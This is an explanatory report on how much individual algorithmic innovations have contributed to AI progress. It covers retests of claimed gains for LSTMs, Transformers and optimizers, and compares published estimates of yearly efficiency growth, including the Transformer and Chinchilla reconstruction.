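| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 years | *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, read aloud | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster chess games | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens from Google Web and News pages | Under 1 year |
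| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 years | ImageNet | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 years |

The algorithms behind the breakthroughs were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that such algorithms often go unused after publication until someone supplies a large, high-quality dataset.

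Six cases are too few to establish this, and he chose them from the most publicised successes. A fair test would include good datasets that led to nothing and breakthroughs that used old data. His dating also favours his conclusion. He dates each algorithm from an early ancestor, even though most of the systems used a later variant, but he dates Watson's documents from their latest update, even though Wikipedia was ten years old in 2011. If he had also dated the algorithms by their latest variants, most of the difference might disappear. He counts from 1989 for convolutional networks, and using Fukushima's date of 1979 would make the lag 35 years.

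Some of the short dataset lags were almost unavoidable because ImageNet and the Arcade Learning Environment were tests as well as training material, and no system could reach human level on a test that didn't exist yet. Wissner-Gross's table also omits computing power, which grew enormously over the same years and could explain the long algorithm lags equally well. His cases are decent evidence that a new algorithm is rarely enough by itself, but they can't show that a lack of data held progress back.

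### The same four histories, counted four ways

The next table gives one defensible date for each event. For backpropagation, the demonstration date is that of the first convincing demonstration on neural networks, because Linnainmaa's code already worked for rounding errors in 1970. Its adoption date is for the neural networks of the 1980s. The frontier dates are for published models.

| | Idea | Demonstration | Adoption | Frontier |
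|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 1987 | 2012 |
| Convolutional networks | 1979 | 1989 | after 2012 | 2012 |
| Attention | 1991 | 2014 | by 2017 | 2016 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 1991 | about 2025 | 2024 |

Counting these dates by decade gives the following:

| Decade | Ideas | Demonstrations | Adoptions | Frontier effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
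| 1980s | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1990s | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2000s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2020s, to 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A forecaster could use the same four advances to argue that progress has stopped or that it has accelerated, depending on whether they use idea dates or frontier dates. The field had a breakthrough about every five years from 1970 to 1991 by idea date, and none afterward. By frontier date, it had none for four decades and then one about every three years from 2012 to 2024.

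Four hand-picked histories can't show which is true. All four ideas have long histories, so the cells for recent ideas are empty because of how the cases were chosen. The counts also depend on disputed dates. If convolutional networks are dated to 1989, attention to 2014 and mixture of experts to the sparse version of 2017, the idea column has one entry in the 1970s, one in the 1980s and two in the 2010s, and the decline disappears. The frontier dates aren't independent either. AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, so one contest accounts for two of the three frontier entries in the 2010s.

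### Why recent advances are undercounted

Any list of breakthroughs depends on when it was written. Schmidhuber observes that a history of AI from the 1980s would have emphasised theorem proving and expert systems, and one from the early 2000s would have given more space to support vector machines and decision trees. Neural networks dominate histories written in the 2020s because the most famous applications now use them. A list from 2005 might have left out attention and mentioned convolutional networks only briefly.

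This delay can make a steady rate look like a decline. Suppose researchers have one breakthrough idea every two years for forty years, and the wait before the field recognises an idea is equally likely to be anything from zero to thirty years. Each decade then produces five ideas. At the end of the forty years, a historian would count all five from the first decade, about four from the second, two or three from the third and on average less than one from the fourth. The historian could correct for this by dividing each decade's count by the share of ideas that the field normally recognises in the time since that decade. But estimates of that share have to come from ideas that have already been recognised, and their waits may be shorter than those of ideas that have not.

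Leaving out the most recent twenty years would remove much of the distortion, but also the period that matters most to a forecaster. Delayed recognition affects frontier dates less, because by definition the method has already made a visible difference, though secrecy can still hide when that happened.

A list can also include a method that later turns out to be less necessary than it seemed. A list from 2009 might well have included the separate training stage that many researchers then thought deep networks needed, but results from 2010 showed that important applications could do without it.

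Innovations whose advantage grows with compute can be particularly hard to recognise early. Gundlach and colleagues measured an eightfold advantage for the Transformer over the LSTM in very small training runs, and estimate that it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. They also calculate that the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute does about as well as the older rule of Kaplan and colleagues within the range that Kaplan's team tested, and better only in larger runs. Even a careful researcher working in that range would therefore have had little reason to correct the older rule.

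If such a method did worse than existing ones in small experiments, researchers would normally drop it after the first trial. It would then enter the record only if someone with a larger budget tried it again, and a historian might date it to that second attempt.

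## Do claimed advances hold up when they are retested?

Many claimed advances hold up only partly or not at all. When other researchers repeat the comparisons under controlled conditions, most small changes to a standard design give little or no benefit, and some make the model worse.

One common reason that claimed advances don't hold up is unequal tuning. Before training a model, developers choose its hyperparameters. These include the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is how much data the program processes before each step. A poor learning rate can hurt performance more than a good new design improves it. Inventors spend a lot of time tuning their own method, but often compare it with an older method whose settings they copied from an earlier paper, so part of the reported gain comes from the tuning.

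Some gains are luck. Two runs of the same method give slightly different results, because a random seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. Suppose researchers test 19 useless changes and accept any result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. They then have a 62 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

Other gains are real but narrow. A method may help only with the dataset, code or model size used in the original experiment.

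### Retests of recurrent networks

In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each of which differed from it in one respect. The tasks were recognising speech, recognising handwriting and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. They tried 200 random combinations of hyperparameters for each design and task, for a total of 5,400 runs and almost 15 years of processor time. When they compared the best tenth of the runs for each design, no variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM.

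This is weaker evidence against new ideas than it sounds, because six of the eight variants only removed a component. The experiment is more useful for judging earlier additions to the original LSTM, such as the forget gate, which lets the network clear its memory, and peephole connections, which let the gates read the memory directly. Removing the forget gate made results significantly worse on all three tasks, while removing the peepholes made no significant difference. A catalogue of LSTM innovations should therefore include the forget gate, but has little reason to include peepholes. The learning rate alone accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation in results, so a badly tuned comparison could favour the wrong design.

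Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested two designs that had apparently overtaken the LSTM: the recurrent highway network and a design that Google researchers had found by automated search (NAS). They gave each design the same number of parameters and used the same automatic tuner. The next table shows perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss; lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text.

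| Design | Best earlier result at a similar size | After equal tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Its lead was probably not luck, because changing only the random seed moved perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable. The LSTM also won on a second dataset, Wikitext-2. On a third, Enwik8, it tied with the highway network, and both did slightly worse than the best published highway network, which had trained for about ten times as long.

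Some of the LSTM's improvement came from real innovations unrelated to the choice of recurrent design. Without a form of dropout adapted to recurrent networks, the best LSTM's perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5. Without sharing one table of word vectors between input and output, it rose to 63.2. Much of the progress in these years therefore came from techniques that worked with all three designs, and it would be a mistake to credit it to the newest one.

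In a similar test, Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with an LSTM based on the practices that Melis and colleagues recommended. They tuned the learning rate for both designs and still measured a large advantage for the Transformer.

### Do Transformer modifications transfer?

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the most popular models used few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 variants in a single codebase and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. They kept either the parameter count or the number of operations roughly equal where possible. They pretrained every variant on the same text and tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each variant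 separately to translate English into German.

Most variants gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly minor changes, changes that added parameters or made the model slower, and methods that came from the same codebase. Among the minor changes, SwiGLU, a new activation function, cut the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 with almost no slowdown. RMSNorm, a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range, cut the loss from 1.838 to 1.821 and made training about 5 per cent faster.

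Methods from the same codebase may have succeeded because small details of the code matter a great deal, or because the shared settings suited these methods, several of which came from the retest's co-authors. To rule out mistakes in their own versions, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all six confirmed it was correct.

Narang and colleagues kept the hyperparameters almost entirely fixed, whereas Greff and Melis had tuned every design separately. They argued that a truly useful change should work without special tuning, which is a reasonable standard for someone who wants an easy improvement. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Tuning lowered its loss after an eighth of the training from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the standard model's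 2.182. However, people found the commonly used settings for the older method, so keeping them fixed favours that method. A variant that fails under these settings may still be better once somebody learns how to train it.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications. Their baseline model had 1.2 billion parameters and already included SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two of the changes that had passed the 2021 test. They trained each model on 23 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 tests. Three runs of the baseline averaged 48.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

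Zhao and colleagues used a stricter threshold for significance because they were making 19 comparisons. Only two modifications passed it, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points, while five were significantly worse than the baseline. The team then tried some of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm, one of the two that had passed, failed to train at this size with any of three random seeds. Softpick, the other, still beat the baseline but fell from first place to sixth.

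The results at 3 billion parameters are more favourable to the modifications than the paper's title suggests. Seven promising modifications finished training, and all of them beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The baseline was run only once at this size, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look good. However, the gaps are several times the variation that Zhao and colleagues saw between runs of the smaller model. Alternatively, several of the changes may help a little, and the first test was too weak to detect it. With one run for most modifications, the stricter threshold required a gain of about 0.6 points, and many useful changes could be smaller than that.

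Zhao and colleagues also found that replacing the usual attention weights with a sigmoid function raised loss by only 2.4 per cent but lowered the average test score by 16 points. Most measurements of compute-equivalent gain use loss, so they could miss a failure of this kind.

### Optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns calculated corrections into changes to a model's parameters. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, despite claims in many papers that other optimizers train them 1.4 to 2 times faster.

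Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many of these comparisons used a weak baseline. Several used AdamW settings copied from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for new optimizers.

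Wen and colleagues then compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned the hyperparameters one at a time, repeating until no change gave a significant improvement. For the largest models, where a full search would have taken too much compute, they predicted the best settings from results on the smaller models. They measured speedup in the same way as a compute-equivalent gain, but in training tokens instead of compute, using a curve fitted to AdamW's results.

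No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of scaling each parameter separately, but at 1.2 billion parameters they were only about 1.1 times as fast. At that size, models trained with Muon did no better on ten tests than those trained with AdamW. The speedup is also measured in tokens rather than time. Each step with a matrix-based optimizer can take up to 10 per cent longer, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain.

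Wen and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their runs. It predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they did not train a model of that size to check. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon, which suggests that they expected it to help.

The retests don't fully agree either. In a benchmark published at about the same time, Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, above Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov's team tuned most thoroughly on batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team used batches of at least 400,000. Wen's team also used higher learning rates for their mid-sized models. Both teams could be right about their own conditions, in which case there is no single speedup for a catalogue to record.

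### Good ideas that fail their first test

Bad tuning can also make researchers reject a method that works. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is an older optimizer that uses one learning rate for every parameter, whereas Adam adjusts the step size for each. Researchers had reported that SGD could not train Transformer language models. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) looked for conditions in which SGD would work, tuning both methods on a 160-million-parameter model and using the same 1.3 billion tokens for every run. SGD with momentum (which carries over part of the previous steps) matched Adam with batches of 64 short passages but was much worse with batches of 1,024. It also beat Adam on a billion-parameter model in a five-day run with very small batches.

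SGD with small batches is still impractical for large models because it requires many more sequential steps and leaves most of a large computer idle. Developers were right to prefer Adam for their purposes, but the claim that SGD cannot train Transformers was too broad. Adam's measured advantage over SGD depends heavily on the batch size used in the comparison.

Small experiments can overstate or understate how well a method works at larger scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". He was describing unpublished work, so outsiders cannot check how many gains there were originally or how large they were, but HybridNorm and the new optimizers fit his description. The Epoch post adds that some important methods would probably have looked like a waste of time on a model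 as small as GPT-2. Its examples are reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide its post-training.

In a milder example from the 2026 retest, a combination of two modifications, QK-Norm and GeGLU, was indistinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters but scored highest at 3 billion. A researcher who kept only the significant results from the smaller model would have dropped it. Zhao and colleagues may also have tested another method, HyperConnections, unfairly, because their shared code could not accommodate part of the original design. Its failure in their test is therefore poor evidence against the full method.

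### Training-speed contests

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. All entrants train on the same text with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A new entry must beat the previous record, and entrants must repeat their runs to show that they did not reach the target by luck. Participants cut the time from 45 minutes at the start in 2024 to under three minutes by January 2025, and they have lowered it further since.

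The contest largely avoids weak baselines, because many people have already tried to speed up the current record-holding method. It also gives each change a date and a measured effect. But the effect is measured in time saved, which may come from using the chips better instead of from needing fewer operations. The time saved also depends on the order of the changes, since a technique that would have saved ten minutes at the start might save only a few seconds now. Without further tests, the records cannot show how much each technique would contribute alone.

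Results from a model that trains in minutes can't show what will help one that trains for months. Muon became known by doing very well in the speedrun. Wen and colleagues confirmed a speedup of at least 1.3 times at roughly that model size, but most of it disappeared in a model only about ten times larger. AlgoPerf, a separate competition for training methods, covers several tasks, so it is a better test of whether a method is general. Matrix-based optimizers also had an advantage there, but Wen and colleagues saw that advantage shrink only when they ran larger models.

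### What a catalogue should require

A catalogue should list an innovation as an improvement only if researchers have compared it with the old method and tuned both with similar effort. The baseline should have been run several times, so that readers can tell whether the gain is larger than the usual variation between runs. At least one successful test should come from people other than the inventors, using different code. Narang and colleagues also recommended testing on varied tasks, and Zhao and colleagues added a check at more than one model size.

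The entry should then give the gain and the test conditions. "Muon, 1.3 times faster than AdamW at 130 million parameters and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion" is much more useful than "Muon, 2024". Whoever compiles the entries should also avoid multiplying their gains, because improvements can overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7.

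Few innovations in the existing catalogues would meet all these conditions, and some never could. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials to tune one small LSTM, and nobody will run that many with a frontier model. For methods that matter only at great scale, adoption by several competing developers may be the best evidence available. It is weaker evidence than a retest, since developers copy each other and may keep a familiar method out of caution, but each has at least risked an expensive training run on the method. A catalogue could list such methods under a separate heading and leave the size of the gain blank.

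Rejected methods should stay in the records, along with the scale and settings at which they failed, so that someone can try them again under better conditions. Recent entries need particular care because other researchers have had little time to retest them. A list that includes every published claim will probably contain too many small recent innovations and still omit some large ones that have yet to be recognised. A forecaster cannot assume that these errors cancel out, because a dozen false 5 per cent improvements do not offset the omission of an advance as large as the Transformer.

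## How much did individual breakthroughs contribute to progress?

The move from the LSTM to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and training text probably account for most of the fall in the compute needed to pretrain language models between 2012 and 2023. Most other innovations that researchers have tested separately have a compute-equivalent gain below 2. The ranking of these innovations is more certain than the size of their gains, because the main evidence comes from very small models.

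A breakthrough's share also depends on the estimate of total progress, and those estimates vary widely.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. They retrained public versions of well-known image networks and counted the operations each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Over most of the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold.

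They also tried to divide the gain among innovations, though mostly from indirect evidence. They credited a factor of 4.3 to sparsity, which means leaving out many of the connections in a network. They credited a factor of 5.8 jointly to batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, and residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it. Automatic search for better designs contributed a factor of 1.8. These factors multiply to about 45. However, the inventors of batch normalisation had reported a 14-fold saving from that technique alone, on a harder accuracy target. If every inventor's figure were right and the gains multiplied, the total would have been well above 44.

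Some real improvements don't appear in the total. The network VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed more compute to reach every level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach, so by this measure it was a step backward.

The total also depends on details of the measurement. AlexNet's inventors trained it for 90 passes through the data, but it was almost as accurate after 62. If they had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. The accuracy target can matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times of 7.7 months for a target of 60 per cent accuracy and 0.67 months for 88 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, this is because early networks can reach an easy target with more compute alone, so little of the progress is attributed to better algorithms.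 They might never reach a hard target with any realistic amount of compute, so nearly all of the progress is then attributed to algorithms.

### Language models, 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues avoided choosing a single target by fitting one formula to many models. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They then took the Chinchilla scaling law and added a term for time:

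L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b measure how fast the loss falls when model size N and data D stay the same. The main version leaves out the irreducible loss E because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

Dividing a by α gives the yearly growth in effective model size, which is the growth in N that would have had the same effect as a year of better methods. Dividing b by β does the same for data. Since compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up to the growth in effective compute. The central estimates were a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040, so the sum is about 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed loss halves in ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or just under nine months. The researchers also refitted the formula to resampled data and got a median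 of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

They extrapolated this trend to a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. That is 14.4 halvings, or one every eight months for nine and a half years. The total is very sensitive to the halving time. Over the same period, a halving time of 14.3 months would give a gain of about 270-fold, and one of 4.5 months would give more than 50 million-fold.

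No model in the dataset shows a gain close to 22,000-fold. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute for a direct comparison, so the figure relies on an estimate of the compute an old method would have needed if its scaling law had continued to hold. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that some innovations might do little for small models.

Although this total is large, growing compute contributed more than better methods. Training compute rose about a million-fold over the period. In a separate analysis, the researchers attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the fall in loss to larger models and datasets and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms.

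### Whitfill's criticism

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that their algorithms differ in quality, and that developers choose how much data to use after learning from small experiments how good their algorithms are. This can bias the estimate in either direction. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes part of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates progress. If they use less data because they don't need more to beat their competitors, the fit overestimates progress.

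Whitfill tested this with simulated results, using the real dataset sizes and publication dates. He set the true growth in data efficiency at 45 per cent a year. The standard method gave 16.5 per cent when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

One piece of evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress is too high. They put β at 0.04, whereas experiments that keep the algorithms fixed put it at about 0.37. Because the formula divides by β, a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be about six years and the total gain would be about 3-fold, not 22,000-fold.

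A correction that large is hard to accept, since later experiments in tiny models directly measured a gain of 7.9. Whitfill calls the correction a first pass and says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested one, which is that about 80 per cent of their models with known compute lie in a range where the Kaplan and Hoffmann scaling laws have similar slopes. This makes the two laws hard to distinguish using their data. The criticism still makes their confidence interval look too narrow, because it doesn't account for this kind of bias.

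### Later estimates

More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They assumed that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They estimated the slope from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained several sizes with the same recipe in each generation. They attributed any improvement beyond what they expected from added compute to better methods.

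Required compute fell an estimated sixfold each year, but this estimate is very uncertain. It is fivefold for the original LLaMA models, fourfold for LLaMA 2 and twentyfold for LLaMA 3.1, and the range is 1 to 50 with confidence intervals included. The estimate rises to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, when it is based on the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models.

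Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first achieves it. For each of several levels of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. For 2023 to 2025, the median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls about 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

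Lines like these often rest on only a few models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that were a trend, it would mean a fivefold improvement every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in required compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
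| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across model families |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress, including post-training | 20-fold expected | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold, as a best guess | 2 to 50 (80%) |

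*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, compares the 2024 estimate with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling cost of running models. The post argues that the three figures describe quite different things, so their similarity does not confirm how fast the compute needed for training has fallen.

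The changes developers made don't easily explain the higher rates. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to account for a gain that large. Better data may explain part of the gap. The other main explanation is that a few changes became more valuable as training runs grew.

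### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for total progress in terms of individual innovations. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and retuned the learning rate. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

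| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position embeddings instead of the Transformer's original method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of the older GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

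Even these small gains partly overlap. The researchers built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position method and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but the fitted curves gave only 1.33, and a direct comparison of individual training runs gave 2.7. The same overlap explains why the modern Transformer's measured advantage over an LSTM at this loss was 7.9 rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplication.

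They attribute this to how the parts of a modern model suit each other. They compare the test to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would work worse than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

Gundlach and colleagues then used estimates from other papers for the changes they could not easily test. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total of about 76. The 2024 estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times as large. Either that estimate is far too high, or some of the gains are much larger in big models than in a model with 3.6 million parameters.

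### LSTMs and Transformers at different scales

To find out, the researchers trained modern Transformers, Retro Transformers and LSTMs. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each design, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and used the results to set the learning rate in the main runs. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute.

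Reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the Retro Transformer. The four later changes lowered the curve slightly but barely altered its slope. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067, so it fell further behind as training runs grew. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. The Transformer's slope was almost the same with SGD as with AdamW.

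Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, taken as typical of notable models in 2023, gives the Retro Transformer an advantage of about 1,300 times over the LSTM. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for the Transformer was far lower, at 7.2 times (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7).

Much of the difference probably comes from the formulas. The 2024 team assumed that switching to the Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. If the true advantage grows with compute, and compute grows every year, much of the growing advantage will appear in such a formula as an effect of the passage of time. The team also tried versions in which the exponents change over the years, and these fitted the data about as well. The experiments matter because the historical record alone can't show whether progress came from a steady supply of new methods or from a change in slope.

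Gundlach and colleagues state that the 2024 study put the Transformer's gain at a factor of 60. That number comes from Hernandez and Brown, who found that the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 translation system. Their result is reasonably consistent with a growing advantage, and so is Sanderson and colleagues' estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain for runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### What the Chinchilla rebalancing was worth

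The Chinchilla rebalancing is also scale-dependent, but for a different reason. The older rule for dividing compute becomes more wasteful as budgets grow.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla loss formula is correct and used it to calculate the loss of a model that follows the older rule of Kaplan and colleagues. They then calculated how much compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss.

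With a budget of 10²³ FLOP, for example, the older rule recommends about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 2.12 for this model. A balanced model could reach the same loss with about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, so the correction has a gain of about 7. Their equation gives the following values at other scales:

| Training compute | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
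| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 |

Later researchers traced the original error partly to the small models in Kaplan's experiments. His team also left some parameters out of its count and used the same warm-up period (the early steps in which the learning rate rises) for every run.

The calculation shows how much the correction would have helped a developer who followed the old rule exactly, and it is unclear how many did. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.44 tokens per parameter, using roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The old rule would have recommended a model about four times larger, trained on much less text. For a run of that size, the equation gives a gain of about 25, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated about 4 using a different calculation. The equation probably exaggerates the practical benefit in the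 largest runs. At the scale used in the reconstruction, its estimate of 3.7 is more plausible.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results into a total gain of 3,360 at the compute levels of 2023:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
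| All other changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, and only their logarithms add up. Ordinary percentages would sum to more than 100, since the total gain would be 73 per cent lower without the rebalancing and 99.7 per cent lower without the Transformer. On the logarithmic scale, the two together account for 88 per cent.

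The figure of 352 depends on the figure of 3.7. The Transformers in the experiments already had a good balance between size and data, so the researchers could measure only the product of the two gains, about 1,300. They divided this by 3.7, the calculated gain from rebalancing, to get 352. If that calculation is wrong, the Transformer's share changes but the combined 88 per cent does not.

Most of the remaining 2.6 is the twofold gain for mixture of experts, which the team took from other papers. The team left out better data and tokenization because the estimates were too uncertain. The 88 per cent is therefore a share of the gains the team included, not of all progress between 2012 and 2023.

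### How one invention can look like many

Suppose a developer trains a Transformer in 2018 and another in 2023, using the same method but a thousand times more compute. The numbers are invented, but the difference in slope is close to the one in the experiments.

| Year | Transformer's compute | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the 2018 Transformer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
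| 2018 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 100 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 |

Efficiency grew by 58 per cent a year for five years relative to the LSTM, as if researchers had found a new improvement every year, but it did not grow at all relative to the 2018 method.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with their own estimates. They imagine a series of modern Transformers with mixture of experts, with training compute growing as fast as it has in real training runs. Measured against LSTMs, the gain rises by about 63 per cent a year. Measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, it stays at a factor of 2, so the growth rate is zero. Because both rates describe the same models, an estimate of yearly progress means little without a stated reference algorithm.

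The team estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes since the LSTM are worth only about a factor of 20, so a university group training small models has gained far less from the past decade's methods than a company training large ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which the benefit of better algorithms depends on compute. The usual model is C = A · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms help equally at any scale. In the paper's alternative, C = min(A, T) · T, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. If compute stops growing, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

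### How reliable is the reconstruction?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* goes too far in treating the experiments as conclusive evidence that the usual model is wrong. By the 6ND rule, the largest runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the reconstruction extends their curves to roughly 65,000 times that level. Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, described its method as "heroically extrapolating" and did not want to rely too much on one study. It added that the difference in slope might itself change with scale, so it could be smaller or larger in large models than in tiny ones.

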